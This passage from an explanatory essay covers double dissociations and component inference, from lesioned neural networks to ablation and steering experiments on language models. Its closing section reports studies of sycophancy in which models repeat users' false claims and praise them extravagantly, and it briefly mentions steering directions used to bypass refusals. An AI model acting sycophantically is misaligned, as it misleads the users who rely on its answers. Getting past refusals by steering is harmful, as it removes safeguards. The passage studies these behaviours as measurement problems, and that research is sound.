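When C is 0.02, the sum falls by 2 per cent and the output hardly changes. When C is 2, which can happen if other contributions have the opposite sign, the sum changes sign and the output is wrong. Bullinaria found many contributions larger than the whole sum in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few in one with 100. Individual units in the smaller network could therefore act almost like modules for particular items.

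In a large network, removing a random share of the hidden units shrinks all the sums by roughly the same factor. Suppose an output is correct if its sum is above 2.2, and the original sum is 8 for a regular word and 4 for an irregular one. The irregular word fails once damage reduces the sums to 55 per cent of their original size, while the regular word stays correct until they fall to about 28 per cent.

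Regular words end up with the larger sums because training on one regular word improves the reading of others. In Bullinaria's reading network, further training on "dint" improved the reading of "tint", but training on "pint" made it worse.

Random damage to a large, uniform network therefore changes something close to one shared quantity, and performance on both kinds of word rises with that quantity. This pattern rules out a double dissociation between patients, for the reason given in the previous section.

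The result therefore limits what can be concluded from the small networks. For example, the patient KT could read all the regular words and made-up words on a test but only 47 per cent of irregular words. Another patient, WB, could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Networks with a single route from letters to sounds reproduce KT's errors when damaged, but Bullinaria argues that they cannot reproduce WB's. If he is right, this pair of patients is evidence against that kind of network. Chater helped to show that the small-network results were misleading, but he still rejects double dissociation as a general principle for discovering cognitive structure.

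Bullinaria estimates that avoiding the small-network problem can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the network needs to learn the task. By that standard, some of the spread that Plaut saw may have come from having only ten units in each hidden layer.

Large networks can still produce double dissociations under special conditions. More frequent training on an item also makes it more resistant to damage, so frequent irregular words can be as robust as rare regular ones. In one simulation, Bullinaria trained a network about 30 times as often on each irregular item as on each regular one. Light damage then mostly impaired regular items, and heavy damage mostly impaired irregular ones. He could produce a full double dissociation by comparing a network that had lost hidden units with one that had lost connections.

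The method of damage therefore matters. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) found in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* that researchers had removed units, removed connections, scaled connections down or added noise, and had often assumed that these methods were equivalent. Bullinaria found that they usually gave similar results, but in this finely balanced case the difference between them was enough to create a double dissociation.

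Frequency can also mislead researchers about what a lesion selectively impairs. In 1993 Virginia Marchman reported that damage to a network impaired regular past tenses more than irregular ones, the opposite of the usual result. But she had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Bullinaria reproduced her finding by changing only the frequencies, so the damage probably spared the irregular verbs because they were frequent rather than because they were irregular.

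### How both sides can be right

Bullinaria and Chater asked what random damage usually does to a uniform network, while Juola and Plunkett looked at the most unusual results. *Stochastic double dissociations in distributed models of semantic memory* (1999) reports both kinds of comparison, using a thousand random lesions of each network. On average, only modular networks showed a double dissociation between knowledge of living and non-living things. But among the rare, extreme results, the researchers found double dissociations in every network, modular or not.

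Plaut's case differs because his two lesions were in different places. Bullinaria accepts that the two places contributed differently to reading concrete and abstract words, and thinks he and Plaut disagree only about whether to call those places "modules".

The clean-up connections were a component in the sense used here, because they did a specifiable job, correcting an approximate meaning, and Plaut could damage them separately. They weren't dedicated to concrete words, since the network also used them for abstract words. Plaut was therefore right to reject a module for each kind of word, and Bullinaria was also right that damage to two different parts had produced the effect.

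Malharin and colleagues tested whether the result would hold in a simpler design. Their network had 51 units for letters and 113 for features of meaning, with no hidden units in between. It had only two sets of connections, one from the letter units to the meaning units and one among the meaning units. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words and made ten copies of each. They then removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections in one set or the other.

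| Connections damaged | Average result | Individual networks |
|---|---|---|
| From letters to meaning | abstract words worse | some had the opposite deficit at every level of damage |
| Among the meaning units | concrete words worse | almost all had the same deficit |

The averages match Plaut's, so the division of labour did not depend on his more complicated layout. Malharin and colleagues also count the mixed results in the first row as a double dissociation caused by damage to a single place.

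That second claim is weaker. They counted a network as having a concrete deficit if it did worse on concrete than on abstract words, and an abstract deficit if it did the reverse. Like the two patients in the previous section who differed only in amount of damage, two networks can have opposite deficits by this definition even if one does worse than the other on both kinds of word.

Their measure of error also complicates comparisons between the two kinds of word. It was the distance between the meaning the network produced and the correct one, calculated across all the features. If the output went blank, a word with 16 features would have an error of 4 and a word with four features an error of 2. Losing features could therefore produce larger errors for concrete words, because they had more features to lose. This may have contributed to the concrete deficits, but it can't explain why damage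 to the other connections usually had the opposite effect.

### One mechanism with opposite faults

Bullinaria and Chater's result applies to damage that weakens everything together. A large network can still show a double dissociation if damage can push one important quantity either up or down. Ganis and Chater had built such a network in 1991. It drew a curve by calculating each new value of x from the previous two:

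next x = λ × current x × (1 − previous x)

The number λ sets the strength of the feedback. The points form a spiral when λ is below 2 and a loop when it is above 2. Ganis and Chater used values such as 1.95 and 2.05. They spread each step of the calculation over a group of units, so that no single unit mattered much.

Losing mostly excitatory connections, which raise the activity of other units, reduces the feedback. Losing mostly inhibitory connections, which lower it, has the opposite effect. Changes of 5 per cent are enough to disable either task:

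| Network | Asked for a spiral | Asked for a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | λ = 1.95, spiral | λ = 2.05, loop |
| Feedback 5% weaker | λ = 1.85, spiral | λ = 1.95, spiral |
| Feedback 5% stronger | λ = 2.05, loop | λ = 2.15, loop |

The first damaged network can no longer draw loops and the second can no longer draw spirals, even though the same units draw both. This shows how a single quantity can impair one ability when it is too low and another when it is too high. Making the network larger does not remove the problem, but it makes random damage less likely to hit mostly one type of connection, unless the two types are in different places or respond differently to some chemical change.

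The opposite deficit can even come from the network's input. McClelland and Lupyan trained a single network on regular and irregular past tenses. Without interference, it learned both perfectly. When they removed 80 per cent of the connections before training, it reached 75 per cent on regular verbs but only 22 per cent on irregular ones. When they instead left the network intact but hid the regular ending 60 per cent of the time, as if a child could not hear the "-ed", it reached only 38 per cent on regular verbs but 97 per cent on irregular ones.

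The two causes were separable, since McClelland and Lupyan could change either without changing the other. But they were the number of connections and the quality of the training examples, neither of which was a mechanism for regular or irregular verbs.

### Comparing each unit's effect with its job

These experiments mostly compared the effects of damage with the layout the researchers had chosen. Within a layer, training also creates structure that nobody designed. In *Functional localization and double dissociations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) therefore worked out what individual hidden units responded to and compared this with the effect of removing each one.

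One task, from Bullinaria and Chater, was to copy a string of eight zeros and ones but flip the last three digits whenever the first four were all the same. Medler and colleagues trained 20 networks on it, each with 16 hidden units, and removed the units one at a time. On average, about four units in each network impaired the ordinary strings more when removed, and about five impaired the exceptional strings more. Removing any of the others impaired both about equally or had no visible effect.

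In the network they describe in detail, these effects matched the units' functions quite well. Three units responded to the exceptional strings, and removing any of them mainly impaired performance on those strings. Ten others each encoded a single digit of the input, and removing them mostly impaired performance on the ordinary strings. Three units had no function the researchers could interpret, and removing them had little effect.

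A second task, judging logical arguments, showed how the method can go wrong. Removing one unit caused 192 errors, all on arguments of the form "not both … and", and analysis confirmed that the unit specialised in that form. The analysis also showed that another unit responded to both "not both … and" and "if … then" arguments. Removing that unit caused errors only on "if … then" arguments, which made it look like a specialist in those. The other units presumably carried enough information about the "not both … and" form to cover its loss.

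Removing a unit therefore revealed one of its jobs, but not all of them. Medler and colleagues conclude that local damage can have selective effects only if there is some specialisation, but that the effects alone would have led them to the wrong account of the network. Single units also matter more in these small networks than in Bullinaria and Chater's larger ones.

### Looking for a Donkey Kong transistor

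Nobody designs the inner workings of a trained network, so even Medler and colleagues had to infer what the units did. A microprocessor is a stricter test because engineers know the purpose of every part. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and video games. The simulation reproduced the chip's 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing.

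They chose three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". They disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

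Disabling some transistors stopped only *Donkey Kong*, and disabling others stopped only *Space Invaders*. This is a very clean double dissociation, because each game either started or did not. It also has none of the randomness that Juola and Plunkett described, since the simulated chip does the same thing every time.

But the chip's transistors form general-purpose circuits that do things like add or store numbers, and none is specific to *Donkey Kong*. The games are different lists of instructions that the chip fetches and carries out with the same circuits. If only one of the three games needs a certain operation during start-up, a fault in that operation will stop only that game, though a fourth game might need it too. Jonas and Kording therefore thought the selective effects were unlikely to carry over to other games.

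The experiment identified transistors that mattered, and each has a real function. But it would be a mistake to define that function by the game that failed without the transistor. Chater had already raised the same problem in the abstract, with an example of two tasks that differ in one small step.

The transistors' activity was misleading too. Jonas and Kording found some whose switching closely tracked the brightness of the dot most recently drawn on the screen. They knew from the chip's design that none of the five they examined was directly involved in setting that brightness.

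They suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running. For instance, a program that only added numbers would have separated the adding circuits from the rest far better than a game does. Knowing what to look for would also have helped, since someone who suspects that a chip contains an adder can design a test for one.

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison with brains "provocative, but misleading". Brains have many circuits that can take over when others fail. And a chip's programs are separate from its hardware, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware".

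The second objection applies only partly to language models. A model's abilities are in its trained weights, as a brain's are in its connections, not in a separate program for each task. But the same weights perform very different tasks depending on the text the model receives, much as the chip runs different games. A part that matters for only one task in an experiment may therefore do something more general that the other tasks did not need.

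### Planting a mechanism in a transformer

Transformers with planted mechanisms have a known design, like the microprocessor, but are built from the same attention heads and MLPs as a language model. Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, translates a short human-written program directly into a transformer's weights. InterpBench is a collection of transformers trained to carry out known programs in known parts of the network, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary models than Tracr's are.

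A test of double dissociation could use two simple tasks. Given a list of letters, the model either reports whether the number of letters is odd or names the middle letter. The designer plants three steps:

| Planted step | Odd or even? | Middle letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Count the letters | needed | needed |
| Check whether the count is odd | needed | not needed |
| Find the letter halfway along | not needed | needed |

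Removing the second step should impair only the first task, and removing the third step should impair only the second task. An investigator who found this double dissociation would be right to infer two separate parts, though neither part performs a whole task. Removing the counting step would impair both tasks, which the investigator could easily mistake for general damage.

A third task would help tell these apart. Suppose the model can also report whether the list has more than five letters. If the investigator has correctly identified the counting step, removing it should impair this task too, but removing either of the other steps should not. The investigator should make that prediction before trying the new task. Nobody could have made a successful prediction of this kind from the label "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

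The designer would also need models in which the inference should fail. One could depend on a single quantity, like the feedback in Ganis and Chater's network. Another could spread each planted step over many heads and neurons, so that removing any one head or neuron has little effect. The investigator should not know which model is which.

The investigator would then suppress each head and neuron, and some random groups of them, at several strengths, and record every result, not only the most striking pairs. The score should count the planted steps the investigator finds and the reported components that nobody planted. An investigator who reported a component for every double dissociation might find all the planted steps but also report many components that nobody planted.

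## What would count as a drug, a dose and a response in a language model?

In a transformer with planted steps, researchers can compare the components they infer with the design. They can't do this with an ordinary language model, so they have to rely on experimental evidence, as pharmacologists did before anyone could clone a receptor. A pharmacologist's experiment has four parts, and each has a rough counterpart in a language model.

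| Pharmacology | Language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | An ablation, a patch or a steering direction | Researchers often compute the direction from the behaviour they want to explain |
| Dose | Steering strength, or the fraction of a signal removed | Each model has its own scale, and high strengths damage everything |
| Response | A task score, or the margin between two answers | Different scores can give different verdicts |
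| Tissue | A kind of prompt, or a setting such as chat | All prompts pass through the same weights |

### Directions computed from the behaviour itself

A molecule has the same structure in every tissue, and chemists fix that structure before the experiment begins. Researchers, by contrast, usually make a steering direction from examples of the behaviour itself, by subtracting one average from another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the examples are multiple-choice questions, each paired once with the answer that matches the behaviour and once with the answer that doesn't.

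*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies the same idea to 100 items, on some of which a model's response had "derailed". The researchers used half of the items to derive the direction and the other half to test it. This split guards against a direction that fits only the quirks of particular examples, but the researchers still built the direction from the difference they were trying to explain.

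Suppose a researcher makes one direction from examples of flattery and another from examples of refusal. If each direction changes the behaviour it was made from and leaves the other alone, the result is a double dissociation. But directions made this way are likely to produce a double dissociation for almost any two behaviours whose examples differ on average. They might well do so for flattery in French and flattery in German, which few people would assign to separate components.

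The examples may also differ in ways unrelated to the behaviour. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, sentence structure, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing, and warns that the direction may capture one of these instead.

Drugs partly share this problem. Black's group looked for compounds that blocked acid secretion, so it was no surprise that burimamide did. The best evidence for the H2 receptor came instead from burimamide's matching binding constants in the heart and the uterus. Researchers can test a steering direction the same way, by freezing it and then applying it to behaviours and prompts that weren't used to make it.

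Researchers also need to check that the direction affects the model's behavior, because a direction can predict behavior without affecting it, just as a drug can bind to a tissue without changing what the tissue does. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports on three directions that predicted better than chance whether a model would give in and change its answer, with scores of 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Removing the highest-scoring direction reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points, but removing either of the others had no effect.

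### Interventions that agree

Black dealt with side effects by collecting antagonists that were "chemically distinct but pharmacologically homogeneous". The equivalent for a model is a set of interventions that researchers derive independently and that have the same pattern of effects. One might be a direction computed from examples, another the ablation of an attention head, and a third a patch from a different prompt. If all of them impair one response and spare another to similar degrees, the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of how one of them was derived.

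It is difficult to make the derivations independent. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) illustrate this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, where they made two directions for each of five traits, including formality and politeness, in two models. One was the usual difference between average activations, over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. The other was the direction along which the activations varied most.

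The two directions were often very different. Their cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, where 1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. Yet they had similar effects on the text the models produced, always differing by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to later layers ignoring many changes to the model's state. Suppose the state consists of two numbers and later layers use only the first. The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) then have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is −0.92, so neither can be singled out as the model's own representation of the trait. This is less of a problem for inferring components, because Black's antagonists also had little in common beyond what fitted the receptor.

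However, this agreement is weak evidence of a shared component. Both directions came from the same 50 pairs of prompts, so a flaw in the prompts would have affected both. The test also compared the two directions with each other, so they would have agreed perfectly if neither had any effect. Agreement is informative only when each intervention has a clear effect of its own and both leave the same things unchanged.

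### Zeroing, averaging and swapping

A researcher who ablates part of a model doesn't need to compute a direction, but has to choose a value to put in the part's place. One option is zero, though *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that this is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect zero to be the part's resting state. The main alternatives are the part's average value (mean ablation) and its value on another input (resampling).

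*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting an activation into two terms:

activation on this input = average + deviation on this input

Zeroing removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resampling keeps the average and substitutes the deviation from another input.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In Study 1, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its score for the wrong one, then selected 12 neurons, mainly because zeroing them reduced the margin, and tried several replacements for their activations.

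| Intervention | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | −27% |
| Set 12 random neurons to zero | about 0 |
| Give the 12 neurons their average over other capital questions | about 0 |
| Give them their values from a question with the same correct letter | about 0 |
| Give them their values from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |

The zeroing result looked very good by the usual standards. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that the neurons' effects added up almost perfectly. The pattern held when he rephrased the questions, and zeroing the same neurons lowered the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions.

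But the neurons' activations hardly changed between questions: their median size was 2.53, and their median deviation from the average was 0.12. Zeroing therefore changed a typical neuron's activation by about twenty times its normal variation. The answer depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about Paris or any other capital. Similarly, gut muscle needs calcium to contract, but the calcium is present with or without histamine.

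The 12 neurons may still do a general job, and if so they could count as one or more components, but they are a poor candidate for a component that stores capital cities. A researcher could easily have claimed that they store capitals after using only zeroing, or might have missed them after using only resampling. The outcome depends on the neurons as well as the method. In Yavuz's second study, which used questions requiring two steps of reasoning, swapping in values from other questions did disrupt the answers.

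The choice between zeroing and mean ablation sometimes hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a set of school maths problems by 40.6 points with zeroing and 36.3 with mean ablation. The two methods do nearly the same thing when a part's average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares them on grammar tests. The performance drops from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose average activations were near zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often were not near zero.

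Mean ablation can also hide a difference between sets of heads. *Thinking Sparks!* compares heads that the researchers associated with reasoning and heads from the model before its reasoning training. Mean-ablating either set lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so the method could not distinguish them.

Using several methods together is more informative than looking for a single correct one. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compares the effect of swapping a part's value between two inputs with the effect of deleting it. If swapping has the larger effect, the part probably carries content that differs between the inputs. For Yavuz's capital-city neurons, deleting had the larger effect.

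### How the measured response affects the verdict

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the ablation method and six other choices that researchers make when looking for a circuit, meaning a set of connections between parts that accounts for a behaviour. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to work out which of two named people receives something. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 yielded a usable result.

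The combination of ablation method and replacement input accounted for 78.8 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of circuit size. The two most common conclusions were that the responsible circuit was large and centred on the early layers (41 per cent of the usable analyses) or small and centred on the late layers (28 per cent).

In Mahale's study, two analyses chosen at random disagreed 73 per cent of the time. This fell only to 70 per cent when they used the same ablation method, but to 59 per cent when they used the same measure of performance. The choice of response therefore affected the final conclusion more than the choice of ablation did. The study covered only one small model and one task, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

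Similarly, Black first rejected DCI after measurements on whole hearts that mixed the rate of beating with its force. When he switched to strips of heart muscle, where he could measure force separately, DCI had no stimulant effect and blocked adrenaline. In Yavuz's experiment, a researcher who recorded only whether the answers were right would have seen no effect, because the correct letter still scored highest even though its margin was 27 per cent smaller.

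### Prompts as tissues

An intervention can affect a model's responses to two prompts differently because the prompts put the model in different states. Both prompts still go through the same weights, whereas two tissues can differ in their receptors.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that the standard method produces steering directions that shift behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. They link this to "sharp" directions, along which small changes to the steering vector alter the model's behaviour most. Steering along sharp directions reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions they tested, at rates of 53 to 100 per cent.

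Histamine speeds up the heart and relaxes the uterus through the same H2 receptor, so a reversal does not prove that a different component is at work. Averaging over many prompts can hide a reversal, so researchers should report results for each kind of prompt separately before they call a response "spared".

### What a steering dose does

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses the effects of steering strength mathematically in a simplified model and tests the predictions on eleven real models. The analysis predicts that as the strength increases, the probability that the output expresses the target concept follows an S-shaped curve whose position depends on the prompt. The real models mostly behaved this way.

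Individual words follow a different pattern. As steering gets stronger, the probability of most words related to the concept rises and then falls when a few words come to dominate. Steering that works at a moderate strength could therefore seem to fail at a higher one if only a single word is tracked. Steering also changes the probability of other concepts.

In the simplified model, steering always makes the language model worse at predicting ordinary text. At low strengths, this damage grows with the square of the steering strength, while the effect on the target concept grows roughly in proportion to the strength. Halving a low strength should therefore halve the intended effect but cut the general damage to a quarter. This makes low strengths a better test of whether an effect is selective, provided the experiment can detect it.

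At very high strengths, the added direction outweighs everything else in the model's state. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a transformer's output then stops depending on the prompt. Any dissociation between two prompts would therefore disappear, whatever the model's components were.

### Why one strength is not enough

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured whole dose-response curves for the same directions in a chat setting, where the model responded to a single prompt, and in an agent setting, where it worked in a loop and could call tools and read the results. Some tests used a direction to induce refusals, and others used one to bypass them. Pinto estimated the midpoint of each curve, which is the steering strength that produced half the full effect.

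| Model and aim | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |

Each model has its own scale of strength, so only the last column can be compared between models. The direction was more potent in the agent setting in four tests, less potent in Llama, and about equally potent in Qwen2.5-3B. The evidence that potency can decrease is weak, because it comes from one model and the uncertainty interval just included zero when Pinto applied a stricter limit on strength.

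He excluded a much larger apparent decrease from a test that induced refusals in OLMo-2-7B. The agent's response was nearly complete at a strength of 30 but had vanished at 43, where only 1 per cent of outputs were coherent. The fitting procedure had placed the midpoint where the response collapsed.

Researchers had often summarised the difference between settings by a single ratio, the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat at the same steering strength. Pinto found that this ratio depended heavily on the strength. When he induced refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, it ranged from 0.84 to 10. In all five tests he analysed this way, steering seemed to have a larger effect in the agent setting than in chat at some strengths and a smaller effect at others.

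An example with invented numbers shows why a single ratio can't separate potency from efficacy. Suppose that in chat the effect levels off at 50 per cent and the midpoint is 20. In the agent setting, either the midpoint has fallen to 10 (higher potency) or the maximum has risen to 83 per cent (higher efficacy). If each effect equals maximum × strength / (strength + midpoint), the results are:

| Strength | Chat | Agent, if potency is higher | Agent, if efficacy is higher |
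|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 17% | 17% |
| 100 | 42% | 45% | 69% |

At a strength of 5, the ratio is 1.67 on either explanation. Only the higher strength distinguishes them.

In all five tests on Pinto's data, a sideways shift described the difference between the settings better than a change in height did. But in three of the five, the size of the shift changed along the curve, so the two curves did not have exactly the same shape.

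He also tested two explanations that a pharmacologist might suggest. The first was that the same steering strength might be a larger dose in the agent setting, relative to the model's internal state, which was 9 to 14 per cent smaller there than in chat. That would make steering more potent in the agent setting for every model, but in Llama it was less potent. The second was that the agent setting might weaken the signal on its way through the layers, as a tissue might take up less of a drug. But in Llama more of the signal got through in the agent setting, which would also make steering more potent.

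### A test based on shifted curves

A test for models similar to Schild's method could start from the hypothesis that several responses depend on the model's state along one direction. Let b be the value of the state along that direction before steering, and α the amount that the researcher adds. Then:

response 1 = f(b + α)

response 2 = g(b + α)

The functions f and g can have different shapes, as long as neither switches between rising and falling. Now suppose that a second intervention lowers the state along the same direction by β:

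response 1 = f(b + α − β)

response 2 = g(b + α − β)

The researcher must raise α by β to restore either response to its earlier value. This is true at every point on both curves, so both curves shift right by β.

A competitive antagonist behaves differently, because it multiplies the dose of agonist needed for the same response by a fixed factor. In the notation used for burimamide, the extra agonist needed is A × B/KB, which grows with the original dose A. In the model, the extra steering needed is β at every original strength. The table compares the two using invented numbers.

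| | Strength or dose for half the effect, response 1 | Strength or dose for half the effect, response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second intervention | 2 | 4 |
| After lowering the state by 3 | 5 | 7 |
| After a competitive antagonist with a dose ratio of 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

Subtracting along a direction resembles giving an antidote that removes a fixed amount of a drug. The model's curves should therefore keep their shape on a linear scale, not on a logarithmic scale as the pharmacologist's do.

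The test can't fail if the researcher subtracts β with the same direction in the same layer, because adding 5 and subtracting 3 is the same as adding 2. The second intervention has to act by another route, such as ablating an attention head in an earlier layer or changing the prompt. The researcher can then estimate β from one response and predict the shift in the others, much as KB estimated in the heart predicted the result in the uterus. Halving the head's output instead of removing it should also roughly halve the shift, if the head's contribution reaches the steered layer unchanged. Unlike a pharmacologist, the researcher can also measure the state directly and check that it fell by β.

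This is a stricter version of state-trace analysis, because it also predicts how far each intervention should move a point along the single curve.

Normalisation can upset the prediction. A transformer rescales its state to a standard size before each block uses it. If x is the total along the direction (b + α) and r is the size of everything else in the state, the next block receives roughly:

x / √(x² + r²)

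If r stays the same, this quantity still rises with x, and the test still works. But ablating a head usually changes r too. To restore the block's input, the researcher then has to multiply x by the ratio of the new r to the old, which stretches the curve as well as shifting it.

The researcher also could not measure a shift at high strengths. If r is 10, the formula gives 0.995 when x is 100 and almost exactly the same when x is 97, so lowering the state by 3 has virtually no effect.

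If response 2 also depends on a second direction, and ablating the head changes both directions, the two curves will shift by different amounts even though the responses share a component. A failed test is therefore hard to interpret. A successful test is more informative, especially if the two curves have different shapes, but it would establish only that the responses share a quantity, not what produces it.

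### How close anyone has come

Nobody appears to have run the complete test on a language model. The nearest experiment is by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example questions answered in the style of a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They then measured how likely the model was to give the persona's answer to a new question. They also steered the model towards or away from the persona.

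Their formula adds the effects of steering and of the examples:

log odds of the persona's answer = a × m + b + γ × N^k

Here m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the data, and b is again the starting point. The model is more likely than not to give the persona's answer when the log odds are above zero.

Suppose a is 2, b is −6, γ is 1 and k is 0.5, so that N^k is the square root of N. Without steering, the model switches to the persona after 36 examples. With m at 1 it needs 16, and with m at −1 it needs 64. The square roots of these numbers are 6, 4 and 8, so each unit of steering shifts the curve by 2.

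The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths that the researchers had left out when fitting it. The formula could have failed this test, because examples in a prompt and a direction added to a middle layer might not have combined by simple addition. However, the sum held only over a limited range of strengths, and steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues also made their directions in only one way. They did not test whether the shift in one response predicts the shift in a different one, which would suggest a shared component if it did.

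Pinto tried something similar when he compared chat and agent settings. He measured how far the model's state already lay along the steering direction in each setting, and used this and the size of the state to predict how the midpoint would move. Black and Leff had done much the same for tissues, fitting the curves for two drugs in six tissues by changing only the number of receptors. Pinto's prediction failed in three of five tests. In Llama, the agent's midpoint should have been 40 per cent lower than in chat, but it was 21 per cent higher. He measured the starting point only at the last token of the prompt, whereas the steering applied to every token, so measuring more tokens might improve the prediction.

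A simpler task might make the shift test fairer. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The model represents the two numbers along nearly perpendicular directions and adds the representations. Its choice seems to depend mainly on the balance between the two signals. Strengthening the signal for the second number by a fixed amount should therefore shift the curve for the first by a fixed amount.

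The researchers found the two directions by different methods and in different parts of the model, so the shift would not follow from arithmetic alone. Asking the model for the smaller number would provide a second response. The main complication is that some of the neurons involved respond only when the numbers fall within a particular range, so the size of the shift might vary between ranges.

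## Which abilities and behaviours have been dissociated in language models?

Researchers have reported dissociations in language models between flattery and agreement, between memory and reasoning, between two syndromes of language loss, and between languages. They usually chose which parts of the model to change by comparing the tasks they wanted to separate, so we should expect some selectivity. Some results show only that two behaviours depend differently on a shared quantity, while others show two separable causal factors or a distinct component.

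### Flattery and two kinds of agreement

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, could come from one mechanism or several. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours. A model shows sycophantic agreement when it repeats a user's false claim, such as "18 − 12 = 5", despite answering correctly when asked neutrally. It shows genuine agreement when it repeats a true claim, and sycophantic praise when it compliments the user extravagantly, whether or not the claim is true.

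The researchers computed a steering direction for each behaviour from average states. They then added the directions for sycophantic agreement and praise, and subtracted the one for genuine agreement, in one layer at a time. The table gives the average change in the targeted behaviour across layers, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other behaviours in brackets.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
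|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Steering convincingly separates praise from sycophantic agreement. Each steering direction mainly raised the behaviour it targeted, even though both behaviours had room to rise. If both rose with one shared quantity, such as a general tendency to please, steering that raised one should also have raised the other. The double dissociation therefore supports two separable causal factors.

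The evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate is weaker. Without steering, the model accepted nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Genuine agreement could hardly rise and sycophantic agreement could hardly fall, so the researchers steered the first only downwards and the second only upwards. A single tendency to agree with the user would produce the same double dissociation, because strengthening it would mainly make the model accept more false claims and weakening it would mainly make the model reject more true ones.

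Vennemeyer and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8 per cent of its answers before steering, so sycophantic agreement could rise or fall. Steering genuine agreement changed it at least 2.9 times as much as any other behaviour, and steering sycophantic agreement changed it at least 4.5 times as much. We would not expect this if a single mechanism controlled both behaviours. In a test with longer conversations, the result depended on the measure. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement, but the two directions increased the number of times it changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

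The directions also changed from layer to layer. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though it partly recovered from layer 30 onwards. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately. But another pair of factors would give the same numbers. Suppose that the model's state contains one signal for agreeing with the user and a second, perpendicular signal for the user's claim being true, and that the second is k times as strong as the first. Comparing averages would then give the direction (1, −k) for sycophantic agreement and (1, k) for genuine agreement, and their similarity would be:

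cosine similarity = (1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

This equals 0.99 when k is 0.07, and 0.07 when k is 0.93. The similarity would therefore fall as observed if the truth signal were faint in the early layers and nearly as strong as the agreement signal by layer 25. The model would still have two separable factors, but they would be agreement and truth rather than two mechanisms of agreement, so finding two factors does not by itself identify them.

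### Reciting, remembering and reasoning

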